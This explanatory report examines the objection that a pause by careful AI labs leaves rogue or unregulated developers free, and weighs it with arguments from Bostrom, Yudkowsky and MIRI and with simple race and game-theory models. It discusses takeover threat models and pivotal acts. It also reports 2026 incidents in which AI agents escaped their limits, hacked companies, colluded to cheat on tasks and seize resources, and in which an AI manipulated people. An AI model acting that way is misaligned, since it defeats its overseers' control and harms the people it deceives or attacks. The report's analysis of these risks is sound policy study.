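# The objection that an AI pause by responsible labs leaves rogue or unregulated developers free to cause a catastrophe

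## The objection, who makes it and what it is aimed at

If the companies that take the dangers of advanced AI seriously stopped developing it, other companies, states or groups would carry on. One of them could then build a system that causes a catastrophe, and the pause would not have prevented it.

Officials who think talk of extinction is nonsense make this objection, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, described it to general readers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain if all held back but each has reason not to. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors, and the United States risks falling behind China.

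Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over data until the model performs well. The computing power this takes is called compute, and it is often counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Large amounts of compute require specialised chips in large buildings, which a government can in principle find and count. Algorithmic progress makes this count less useful over time, because better methods reach the same capability with less compute.

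A pause is a halt to training or research that would make the most capable AI systems more capable. A slowdown, or "pacing", is deliberately slower progress without a halt. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, stresses this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under his plan, training continues, but companies take the time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. A pause is unilateral if one company or country begins it without waiting for others, and conditional if it starts or continues only if others also pause.

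Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. No lab has solved it well enough to keep scaling up at full speed, OpenAI's chief scientist said in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. (The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sets the bar a little lower, at AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.)

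A remaining developer is one that continues AI development while others pause. It is rogue if it breaks or evades a rule that applies to it, and unregulated if no binding rule does. An American lab that secretly trains a model in violation of an American statute is rogue, while a Chinese lab that ignores the same statute is unregulated. Police and courts can deal with the American lab, but dealing with the Chinese one would take diplomacy or force.

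### Who the "doomers" are

People who believe that AI could destroy humanity are often called "doomers", usually by their opponents. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article that draws on interviews with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, describes a small but influential community, many of whom prefer to call themselves AI safety advocates. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's "AI czar", declared that the doomer narratives had been wrong.

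"Doomerism" has no settled meaning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) used it for the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Eight months later he complained that critics used the same word against Anthropic. That September the digital rights group Fight for the Future observed in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that "doomerism" was going mainstream.

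It also covers very different estimates of the danger, which people in the field call p(doom). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, as Scribner reports. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Others think this outcome is close to certain if anyone builds such a system soon. Someone whose estimate is 10% can reasonably care a great deal about which company builds it first, since a careful one might well succeed, while someone near certainty has no such preference because no company looks careful enough. "Pessimists" is a more neutral name for people whose estimates are high enough to make them consider stopping.

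### The 2023 letter and the reply to it

The present dispute dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The drafters evidently expected the objection, since they asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time.

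Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, refused to sign and replied in TIME on 29 March. He wrote that six months was better than nothing, but that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years and failing at the first attempt would kill everyone. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, cap the computing power anyone could use, and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

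Yudkowsky also described researchers inside the labs applying the objection to their own work. He wrote that many of them expected a catastrophe but told themselves they might as well keep going, because others would continue even if they quit.

Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organised a written debate on pausing, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Every participant thought AI was dangerous and might end the world, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. The organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause.

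Only some of the reasons concerned remaining developers. One complaint was that the labs needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Another was that chips would keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities would leap when it ended (a "compute overhang"). Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones, so extra time then would have been of little use. All three complaints would apply even to a pause that bound every developer on Earth, whereas the objection about remaining developers is aimed only at a pause that leaves out somebody capable.

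### Four premises

Set out in full, the objection rests on four claims.

1. Some capable developer will not stop.
2. That developer can reach a dangerous level of capability, even without the companies that have paused.
3. It can do so before protection exists, whether that means reliable alignment, defences against a hostile AI or the means to shut the project down.
4. One such system is enough for catastrophe.

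The objection depends on all of these claims, which can fail in different ways, and the rest of the report tests them. The second is doubtful if the remaining developers mostly copy the leaders, because they would slow down when they had less to copy. Alexander noted in 2023 that China had so far only copied American advances, and left open whether it could do cutting-edge work itself.

The third premise is about time. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West could stop for just under two years, use the time for alignment research and social preparation, and still get there first. A developer that keeps going limits how long such a pause can last but doesn't make it worthless. But Alexander admits that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how big the lead is.

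People who do not consider themselves pessimists tend to reject the fourth premise. The blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, thinks an AI could kill everyone only if it evaded the other AI systems watching it for long enough to do something like release biological weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise counts well-built AI among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly. But rejecting this premise does not justify a pause, because careful developers have a reason to stay ahead if good AI is the defence against bad AI.

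Opponents often also argue that a pause would make matters worse, which further assumes that the developers who carry on are less careful than those who stop. Alexander finds this plausible, since the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to honour a pause. Decker adds that safety measures take money and time, which a company can spare only if it has some lead over its rivals. If the leaders paused and the others caught up, everybody would therefore take more risks.

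### One starting point, three conclusions

If people accept that other developers will carry on, their conclusions depend on whether they think anyone can make those developers stop and how much they think it matters who builds the system first.

Most pessimists who want a halt think that other developers can be made to stop. They also think it hardly matters who builds superintelligence, because it would kill its builders too, so they conclude that a pause must be worldwide. In notes added to his article in TIME, Yudkowsky conceded that a plan would be hopeless if it needed every country to sign voluntarily. His version needs only a coalition strong enough to enforce the ban on countries that refuse to join. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter, hopes for a gentler approach through international treaties like those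 that regulate nuclear weapons.

Opponents of pausing make the reverse judgements and conclude that nobody should pause. President Trump, rejecting a slowdown in September 2026, told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc reports. Sacks, who had already left the White House, warned in June that overregulation could erase a US lead over China of six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Neither argument depends on a danger of extinction. Trump said that people were bringing up things that "won't happen", and he fears that a pause would mean losing the race.

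Amodei takes the danger seriously but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants a slowdown instead, within limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

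The third conclusion is that nothing will work. Hinton came close to it in May 2023, just after leaving Google. He said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because competition between companies and between countries made the development of AI inevitable (reported in Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). But he added that everyone faces the same threat and ought to be able to cooperate against it. By October 2025 he had joined a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Yudkowsky holds the first conclusion as a prescription, but his forecast matches the third, because he did not expect governments to adopt his plan and expected everyone to die.

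Amodei calls this kind of belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling. Researchers who keep working because they expect others to do so give those others the same reason to continue. Alexander points out that a government can open negotiations and decline to sign until enough rivals have signed, so the claim that China will never agree is a poor reason not to seek an agreement.

### Who the remaining developer might be

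"Somebody else will do it" can refer to at least four kinds of developer, and evidence about one rarely carries over to another.

The nearest such developer is a less careful lab in the same country as the labs that paused. It can buy the same chips and hire the same people, so it may be only months behind. It is also the easiest to stop, since an ordinary law would apply to it. However, Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that labs operating legally would avoid the definition of a "frontier" model by using fewer parameters more efficiently.

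That statute does not apply to a rival state, which in practice is nearly always China. Other governments can refuse to export chips to it, but Alexander expects its own chips to be good enough eventually, and harsher pressure between great powers risks a wider conflict. Belrose thought that countries outside a pause would try to attract AI investment, and that the least safety-minded researchers would work for labs there, many of them remotely. The most important evidence in this case is how far behind such a country is and how fast it could catch up.

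Another concern is a secret state project, possibly run by a government that has signed the agreement and is cheating on it. The risk depends on how much compute a state can hide and for how long. Direct evidence is scarce, so analysts rely on estimates and the record of past weapons programmes. Belrose predicted that illegal private labs inside the pausing countries would train their models remotely on hardware abroad.

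The last kind is a small group that starts from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Another developer has already paid for the training, which is the most expensive step. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the best closed ones. For now, making a downloaded model much more capable probably takes far more compute than a small group has, but this barrier weakens as chips and training methods improve. Alexander expects people will one day be able to train a cutting-edge system on a laptop, though possibly not for decades, and by then regulators would have to restrict ordinary computers to keep a ban in force.

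On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, as Berkowitz reported, all endorsed slower development.

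## Why pessimists think one remaining developer is enough

A slowdown at four companies offers little comfort to someone who thinks a fifth could kill everyone. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, worked out what follows if a technology lets a single user wreck civilisation. Yudkowsky and his colleagues argue that superintelligence is such a technology, even in the hands of people who mean well.

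### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the imagined world, the American government could ban nuclear physics, but students shut out of their field would guess the secret, spies would carry it abroad and foreign scientists would discover it themselves. Police could seize batteries and window panes, but some people would have hidden theirs. He expects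 that many cities would be destroyed, because a few of the millions of people able to destroy one would want to.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which roughly describes the world today, has three features. States cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something highly illegal. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so that many follow their own interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall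 of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, which is well short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Partial restraint helps less when one user of a technology can do more harm. Bostrom imagines a five-person team that needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb, and thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction. If the same effort produced a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

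Removing most of the dangerous people would barely help either. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. With the worst technologies, one willing person is enough, so the number of such people would have to be cut to zero.

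He concludes that one party's caution would do next to nothing against a technology that individuals can misuse, and may not help much where states have strong incentives to take a risk. It could prevent an accident if that party was the one about to cause it, but only if less careful parties did not then rush in. He stated this general form of the objection to a pause by responsible labs four years before the open letter of 2023.

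Bostrom thinks buying a little time can help even if every dangerous technology will arrive eventually, because protective technologies might then come first. For lasting protection, he proposes far more drastic remedies, namely policing that can stop any individual and global governance that can bind any state. In theory, he thinks one superpower could also be enough, if it were strong enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency.

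He mentions AI only in passing, but one of his nuclear examples fits the pessimists' view of it. Suppose the scientists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. Nobody in this example wants to destroy the world, whereas in the example of the battery and the glass, catastrophe requires someone who is able to cause it and wants to. If superintelligence kills everyone whatever its builder intends, every developer capable of building it is dangerous.

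### Yudkowsky's deadline

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists his reasons for expecting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every area, will kill everyone. He does not think alignment is impossible, and writes that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

Yudkowsky argues that developers have only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from their failures, and they can learn from a weak AI's failures too, because people survive them. But the first AI able to kill everyone has to work the first time anyone runs it, which he calls the "first critical try". He also expects some problems to appear only at that level of capability, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its testers.

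Other developers limit the time available to prevent a catastrophe, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. He argues that if all the powerful developers refrain together, that "just delays this time limit", unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. He gives no calculation for the two years or the five developers. His argument could hold even if both numbers are wrong, since a slower spread would only push the deadline back, but the value of a pause depends heavily on how far back.

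The leader also can't prevent a catastrophe by building something harmless. Yudkowsky says that a sponge is very safe, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. The leader's AI has to do something large enough to stop everyone else from building a lethal system, which he calls a "pivotal act". His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because any AI that can stop every rival against their will is powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

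A careful developer in the lead therefore has two bad options. It can run a lethally dangerous system and hope it works on the first attempt, or it can stop and leave the attempt to its rivals. The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky proposed in TIME in 2023 would serve the same purpose as a pivotal act without using AI.

### Why a careful builder is no safer

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book explains the danger, tells a fictional story of how a disaster might unfold and then discusses what to do, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Transformer's *Book Review* summarises the core argument as a claim that intelligence tends to bring power, that companies are building more intelligent systems without being able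 to reliably control their goals, and that those goals would probably conflict with ours.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This applies to careful labs as well as reckless ones, because both work with much the same knowledge. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

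Pessimists divide the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that nobody can yet do the second part, so it makes no difference that a thoughtful lab might well choose a better goal than a thoughtless one. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI can learn the behaviour without acquiring the goal it was meant to serve. In MIRI's analogy, evolution selected people for having descendants, and people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat that modern food has made harmful.

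On this view, careful testing wouldn't make a responsible lab's system safe either. Testing an AI is like watching how someone uses power in a board game when they know you are watching, which reveals little about how they would use real power. If a lab does find convincing evidence that its system is dangerous, MIRI says it can stop, but that "does nothing to prevent other, incautious projects from storming ahead". More money for safety research would not be enough, because the field has too few experts who could recognise a lethal proposal and would reject every proposal if necessary. MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers.

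MIRI (2025) imagines that a single project develops all frontier AI under tight international controls, while governments ban every other project. Even with no rogue developer and no pressure to hurry, MIRI thinks that by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

If MIRI is right, the responsible lab would have killed everyone too, so pausing is no worse than carrying on, even if it leaves less responsible developers free to continue. The pause removes one possible cause of the catastrophe but leaves the others.

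Events in 2026 gave this view some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, reviews the year's events. In May, AI agents began escaping their limits inside OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other companies. The agents worked in groups to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. In a similar incident, Anthropic's AI manipulated people. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the fuller picture that emerged in August was much worse.

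These failures happened at two of the companies whose heads later endorsed slower development, so a reputation for safety evidently did not guarantee control. The failures are less relevant to the claim that a single failure is final, because people survived, investigated and published what they found. Yudkowsky thinks this ordinary way of learning will end with the first lethal system.

### What pessimists say about partial pauses

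Few pessimists think one company's pause would be enough, and some doubt it would help. In a 2023 discussion of Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one supporter of a worldwide pause added that this did not commit anyone to thinking a single lab should stop alone. Another commenter asked whether the position led to the fatalistic conclusion that, if the world needs a thirty-year delay and cannot have one, people might as well play with AGI in the meantime.

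David Manheim, who favoured an international moratorium, argued against a halt by a single company or country in that year's written debate on pausing. He said such a halt would not be credible without assurances, would probably do little about the wider race and would favour the least responsible developers. Commenters on his essay replied that the advantage to the irresponsible hardly mattered, and that a halt by the leaders could gain years. Their first point is sound if MIRI is right that care does not appreciably improve a developer's odds of avoiding catastrophe, but weak otherwise. The second holds only if the remaining developers are years behind.

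Manheim also accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, since he knew of nobody who proposed pausing for a while and then lifting every limit. He wanted governments to start monitoring compute and restricting the most dangerous models while they negotiated a worldwide agreement. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not bring about a permanent arrangement. If none came, the countries that had paused would be left with the partial pause that she and Manheim both thought was a bad idea.

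Pessimists usually object that a partial pause is not enough. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both accept that restraint delays the danger, and they disagree mainly about how much a delay is worth. Two extra years would do little for alignment if the research needs several generations, but they might greatly help diplomacy, especially work on a treaty that covers every developer, such as the one MIRI researchers have drafted. Bostrom cautions that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay international agreements for decades, and that a country that has agreed may change its mind before the last one joins.

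Some people who expect disaster soon have stopped waiting for governments to act. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gives a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if there is no slowdown. He thinks if the leading company fails to solve alignment during a rapid takeoff, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within six to twelve months. He therefore recommends pressing the labs to do this without government involvement, or pressing California to require it. He would turn to Washington only after an incident about ten times as severe as the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This plan makes sense only if restraint by some developers is useful before all of them are bound by it.

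### If misalignment is likely but not certain

Many worried people, including Irving, give odds far below MIRI's. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks there may be a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI makes normal life impossible, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a war. A sympathetic *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's work changes the title to "everyone (probably) dies", but its writer still concludes that building superintelligence under present conditions would be highly unwise.

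Lower odds that any one developer causes a catastrophe have two opposing effects on the argument. A partial pause becomes more valuable than it is to someone who thinks that any builder at all means death, because each developer who stops removes one chance of failure. But the difference between careful and careless labs matters again. If a careful lab would fail one time in ten and a careless one four times in ten, a pause by the careful lab may let the careless one make the first attempt. Even then, having the careful lab go first would help only if its success protected the world from whoever built next. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for people with middling estimates than for MIRI.

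How certain one should be depends partly on how suddenly dangerous AI arrives. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to one of the book's critics, a commenter granted that MIRI's case might be plausible if progress is gradual, but could not see how it would be certain. With gradual progress, the world would already be full of slightly weaker systems when superintelligence arrived, and developers would have learned from them. Yudkowsky answers that practice on weaker systems helps only if every lethal problem appears early and the solutions still work later. The agents that cheated and escaped in the summer of 2026 are some evidence for the critics' view, because their alarming behaviour appeared long before any AI could kill everyone. It is unknown whether all the important problems will appear that early.

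To people who think the risk from AI is low, a pause can seem more dangerous than AI itself. Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2%, but thought a successful worldwide pause would carry a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny, since someone would need the power to enforce it. Bostrom concedes that stronger surveillance could help despots protect themselves, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

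### If people can contain a dangerous system

One misaligned superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe only if nobody can contain it or shut it down. MIRI accepts that a developer could in principle make one harmless by burying it deep underground without network connections or human contact. But MIRI replies that such an AI would be useless, and that companies build AI to affect the world. This is a good reason to expect that someone will release one. It also means that containment, even if it worked, would protect people only from the developers who used it.

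In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible but doubts that an escaped system could wipe out humanity. He mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which an AI kills humanity by 2030 because people stand in the way of its factories. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that an AI could not prepare a coordinated global attack without someone noticing. Greater intelligence would not guarantee success the way greater skill does in chess, because plans in the physical world depend on supply chains and can be disrupted by accidents.

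MIRI replies that a superintelligence would think very fast. At a minimum, they picture it as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, which gives them about two hundred years of thought every week. They admit that experiments would slow such a nation down, but they expect it to plan so carefully that it needs few tests, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that multiply quickly. A pathogen also avoids much of Kaveh's freight problem. In the passage of *AI 2027* that Wennerberg quotes, the AI quietly infects almost everyone before it triggers the disease. Kaveh's point about detection still applies to that plan, and neither side can test its view of how much a superintelligence could hide.

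The amount of hardware required matters too. In 2023, a commenter debating Manheim argued that a superintelligence would need at least ten thousand of the best AI chips, so authorities who suspected an escape would know which buildings to check. Manheim still thought that a single malign superintelligence on the loose would almost certainly destroy the world. Even if the commenter was right about the chips, this protection would weaken as better methods reduced the number needed.

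### If the defenders have the stronger AI

According to Bostrom, some dangers may have no adequate defence, or only one that is much harder to develop than the weapon. This is a problem for Amodei's hope that well-built AI can defend people against carelessly built AI, however large its lead. For example, a defender who must protect every city from a single release of a pathogen can have better AI than the attacker and still lose.

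Using a stronger AI to stop every rival would be a pivotal act, so Yudkowsky's objection to pivotal acts applies here too. But his argument also explains why a careful lab might race. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to eliminate potential competitors, including any second superintelligence that people might build. An aligned superintelligence that arrived first might be equally able to prevent others from building a dangerous rival, and one success would then be enough to protect the world from the remaining developers. Pessimists like those at MIRI do not dispute this, but they deny that anyone knows how to build an aligned superintelligence. They disagree with the labs far more about that than about rogue developers.

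If the labs are right, a pause has a drawback missing from MIRI's argument, which is that it would use up the defenders' lead, though not necessarily at once. Leading labs that stopped training stronger models could still use their existing ones to find software flaws or watch for new diseases, and they would keep an advantage until the remaining developers caught up.

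## Mathematical models of a race in which only some developers stop

The value of a partial pause depends on how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose n developers each build a dangerous system, and each independently has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe. People survive only if none of them causes a catastrophe, which has probability (1 − p)^n, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table compares the risk from five developers with the risk from the two that remain if three pause.

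| Each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe | Total risk with five developers | Total risk with two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 41% | 19% |
| 50% | 97% | 75% |
| 95% | 99.99997% | 99.75% |

If p is 10%, the pause cuts the total risk by more than half. If p is 95%, the total risk barely falls, although the chance of survival rises from about one in three million to one in 400. The pause removes the most risk, about 33 percentage points, when p is near 26%. Two people who agree about which developers would carry on can therefore still disagree about a partial pause because one puts p at 10% and the other at 95%, and much of the dispute about partial pauses comes from such differences over p.

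In practice, the developers' risks are unlikely to be independent, since they all use much the same methods. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with p at 1%, or hard, with p at 95%, which gives an average p of 48%. If the risks were independent at 48% each, a pause by three of the five developers would lower the total risk from 96% to 73%. But if alignment is either easy for everybody or hard for everybody, the pause lowers the total risk only from 52% to 51%. In the extreme case, where either all the systems fail or none does, a pause by only some of the developers does not lower the total risk.

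The effect of a partial pause also depends on how careful each developer is. Suppose three careful developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and two careless ones each have a 40% chance. The total risk is 74%, and it falls to 64% if the careful three pause. But if the careless two then see a chance to win and hurry, raising their own risk to 50% each, the total becomes 75%, slightly higher than if no one had paused.

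These calculations all assume that every developer gets to build its system. If the first successful system protects the world from later ones, only the first developer's risk matters. The number of developers then matters only because it affects who finishes first and how much care they take.

### What a delay is worth

A pause that some developers don't join can still postpone the danger by roughly the time those developers need to catch up. If a lasting remedy, such as reliable alignment or a treaty that binds everyone, has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%. The chance rises to 41% over five years and reaches 90% after 22 years.

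The 10% annual chance of a remedy depends on people working towards one during the pause. If the paused labs moved their staff to other products and governments did not negotiate, the annual chance might be 1%, and a two-year delay would give only a 2% chance of a remedy. The calculation also assumes that a remedy could be found at any time. If alignment needs thirty years of research, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023, and nothing else would help, a two-year delay would only postpone the catastrophe.

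A delay can do harm if it lets a much more reckless developer take the lead. In a simple example, the first successful system protects everyone, the careful leader has a 10% chance of failing, and its rival has a 40% chance. If the leader goes ahead, the risk is 10%. If it stops, the rival arrives two years later. With a 10% chance of a remedy each year, there is an 81% chance that none has come by then, so the risk is 81% of 40%, or about 32%. A remedy would need a 50% chance of arriving each year for the two risks to be equal.

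The answer changes if care makes little difference to safety. If the leader would fail 90% of the time and its rival 95% of the time, the risk falls from 90% to 77% when the leader stops. So pessimists who believe that a careful lab is hardly safer than a careless one have a reason to want even a short delay, provided that somebody uses it.

### How much safety a team gives up to win

The models so far treat each developer's recklessness as a fixed number, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives it from the competition. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with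 probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a team does not know how capable any team is, itself included. If it lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team keeps cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = μ/(en). If this value is more than 1, the team takes every precaution. With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

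The result also depends on what the teams know. This table applies the model's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, where the range of capability is twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

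A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, but the most safety it can maintain is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. This makes precise Decker's remark that a company can spend a lead on safety. Additional teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

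In this model a partial pause can reduce the risk, because the developers that remain have fewer rivals and so take more care. In the top row of the table, where nobody knows which teams are strong, the risk falls from 60% to zero if three of five teams drop out. But if capabilities are public, the risk can rise when the best team withdraws. Suppose that e = 1, and that the best team leads the second by 1 while the second leads the third by only 0.1. The best team takes full precautions and there is no risk. If it withdraws, the second team wins with a safety level of 0.1, and the risk is 90%.

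In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. When more firms share the same total resources in the model, more of the total goes into speed and the outcome is more dangerous. This finding also favours having fewer competitors, but the number of firms does not show which firms have left.

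### The most optimistic developer decides

Teams in these races cut corners because they want to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each member acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best for the group, even if every member wants only the common good. If 100 actors each independently have a 1% chance of deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

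The decision to launch a superintelligence falls to whichever developer most overestimates its safety. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Suppose that launching would be a mistake, and that each of five labs independently has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one launches is 58%. If three labs chosen at random shut down, the chance would fall to 29%.

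But the labs that pause tend to be the ones that already think the danger is serious, and these would not have launched anyway. If that is true of all three, their pause does not change the chance of a launch. This is very close to the objection about responsible labs, though it leaves out other ways a lab can add to the danger, such as publishing methods that a more optimistic rival then uses.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage members of a group from acting alone. It might restrain a well-meaning lab that has misjudged the risk, but a developer that does not care what the others think would ignore it.

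### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who think a pause is hopeless often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to build if the other builds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how beliefs about catastrophe turn one game into the other.

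In this example, a side's payoff is 10 if it wins with an aligned AI, −10 if its rival does and −90 if there is a catastrophe. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system affects the outcome. With a 5% chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, the average payoffs are as follows (A's first, then B's).

| 5% risk | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
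| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because A gains 5 by building while B pauses. Raising the risk to 20% changes the numbers.

| 20% risk | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

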